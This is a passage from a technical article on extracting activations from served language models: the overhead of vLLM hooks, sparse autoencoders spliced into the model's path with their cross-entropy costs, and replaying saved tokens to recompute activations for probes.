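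| *vLLM-Lens* | One layer | About 20% |
| Probe by Wei and colleagues, with CUDA graphs | One layer of 28 | 0.9%, within the noise |
| The same probe | All 28 layers | 10% |

These tools have improved quickly. An early version of IBM's plug-in paused the model while copying values. Yu and colleagues found that this version made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. The current version builds the copying into the CUDA graph by default. Ko and colleagues call the remaining slowdown small but give no figure.

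vLLM has had its own way to extract activations since version 0.18.0, as Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains. In a benchmark by DMI-Lib's developers, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, it reduced the speed of reading prompts by 42% at a batch size of 32, compared with 3% for DMI-Lib. The methods also work on very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes adding a copying step to an inference server and collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, in one night.

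Copying values in the background works only while the connection between the chip and the main computer can keep up. When Yu and colleagues turned on 325 hooks, including attention patterns, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as without them. Skipping the records of some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. Khatri tested the same tradeoff between speed and completeness with a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. Keeping every activation doubled the generation time, while discarding those the probe couldn't keep up with did not slow generation but lost about half the record.

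Reserving 2 gigabytes of memory for the buffer also reduced the largest batch that fitted on one chip from 124 requests to 116.

### A sparse autoencoder in the model's path

Researchers often want a record they can interpret, but a list of 5,120 activations means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned collection. Researchers hope each feature stands for something recognizable, such as a place or a type of error in code.

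*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual design. An encoder turns the activation x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and σ is a function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The autoencoder is trained to make x̂ close to x while using few features.

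The autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, never matches x perfectly. If x is (3.0, 2.2) and the autoencoder represents it as 3 units of the direction (1, 0) plus 2 units of (0, 1), then x̂ is (3, 2). The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is (0, 0.2).

An autoencoder that works on a copy of the activations is just a more elaborate probe. But researchers also insert it into the model's path with a replacing hook, so later layers receive x̂ instead of x and lose whatever was in the error. They do this to test whether the features capture what the model needs, or to change a feature and observe the effect.

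The drop in performance was large in early work on big models. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 and found that the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the loss in nine smaller open models using cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token in an existing text. If cross-entropy rises by 0.08, p typically falls to e^−0.08, or 92%, of its former value. The last column shows the rise when the hook restores the original activation's component along the direction in which activations vary most.

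| Model | Original cross-entropy | Rise with reconstruction | Rise with one component restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

In Pythia-6.9B, the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 21%. Restoring the one component removed 44% of the loss in Qwen-2.5-7B but no more than 11% in any other model.

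This change is systematic, unlike the effect of rounding. Cross-entropy rose in all nine models, and testing on more text would measure the increase more precisely but not remove it. The test also uses existing text, so it doesn't measure any further drift that would occur if the model continued from its own altered tokens.

Adding the error back repairs the damage:

x̂ + (x − x̂) = x

When the reconstruction error is added back to the autoencoder's output, the later layers receive what they would have received without the autoencoder, apart from rounding. Anthropic's researchers used this method in 2024 when they strengthened individual features in Claude 3 Sonnet, changing the feature in the reconstruction and leaving the error as it was. If a researcher raises a feature with direction w by an amount Δ, the original activation x becomes x + Δw, the same as adding a steering vector. Restoring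 the error therefore removes the reconstruction loss but not the side effects of steering.

An operator who only wants to log features can leave x in place and run the autoencoder on a copy, since adding the error to an unedited reconstruction just gives back x. This doesn't change the model's behavior, but a log that lists only the features is still incomplete. The rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces x is a rough measure of how much the model relies on what the log leaves out.

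### Replaying the saved text

An operator can also generate text without hooks, save it, and later run it through a second copy of the model that has hooks. The hooks can't change the text because it was generated before they ran.

This works because each position in a model draws only on the positions before it. Given the same prefix, the second copy computes the same activations as the first, apart from rounding. The second copy doesn't need to choose any tokens, so it can process the whole text in parallel. According to Gond and colleagues, this kind of processing is 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating tokens one by one. Saving tokens also takes less storage than saving activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, one layer's activations for a single token take up about 10 kilobytes in bfloat16, while the token's number in the vocabulary takes up four bytes.

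*vLLM-Lens* reports that researchers commonly generated text with vLLM and then switched to a slower library to study the activations. It describes this routine as slow and inflexible. Replaying text after it has been generated is also too late to stop a harmful answer. Stopping one requires a probe on the live model.

A faithful replay depends on several conditions:

- **The same tokens.** The operator has to save the token numbers as well as the text, because splitting the text into tokens again can give a different result. The saved prefix must include the system prompt and any hidden chain of thought.
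- **The same model.** The second copy needs the same weights and number format. If a steering vector was active during generation, it must be active in the replay at the same positions and strength. A watermark that acts only on the scores or the draw can stay off, since the saved tokens already reflect its choices.
- **The same arithmetic, if the values must match exactly.** *Vosti* (2026) explains that kernels, batching, the splitting of long prompts, speculative decoding and the cache of attention data can all affect the result. Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the server gives them different input.

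Many uses don't need an exact match. Because the tokens are fixed, a rounding difference can't change the text during replay, as it can during generation. Khatri compared activations captured by vLLM and by another library, using two tiny models with random weights and 32-bit numbers. The activations agreed to within the required 0.1% at every token. Number formats with fewer bits would give larger differences, and these could still move a probe score across its threshold if it was very close. In models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference could also change which subnetworks are chosen when the choice is nearly tied.

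An operator can check a replay by saving the probability of each chosen token during generation, which adds only one number per token. If the replay gives clearly different probabilities, at least one of the conditions has failed.

That check also covers a weakness of replay, which shows what the model should have computed from the text even if a faulty server computed something else. In June 2026, corrupted attention data in a cache disrupted one of Wei and colleagues' servers. The model kept producing text, and the only symptom was that it completed fewer tasks. They traced a related fault on a test system, where the server reused cache space without clearing old data. With four requests at once, the model retrieved the right information 20% of the time, compared with 100% after the repair. A replay on a healthy server would have shown normal activations for those wrong answers. To find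 the cause, an operator would need some values copied from the live model to compare with the replay.
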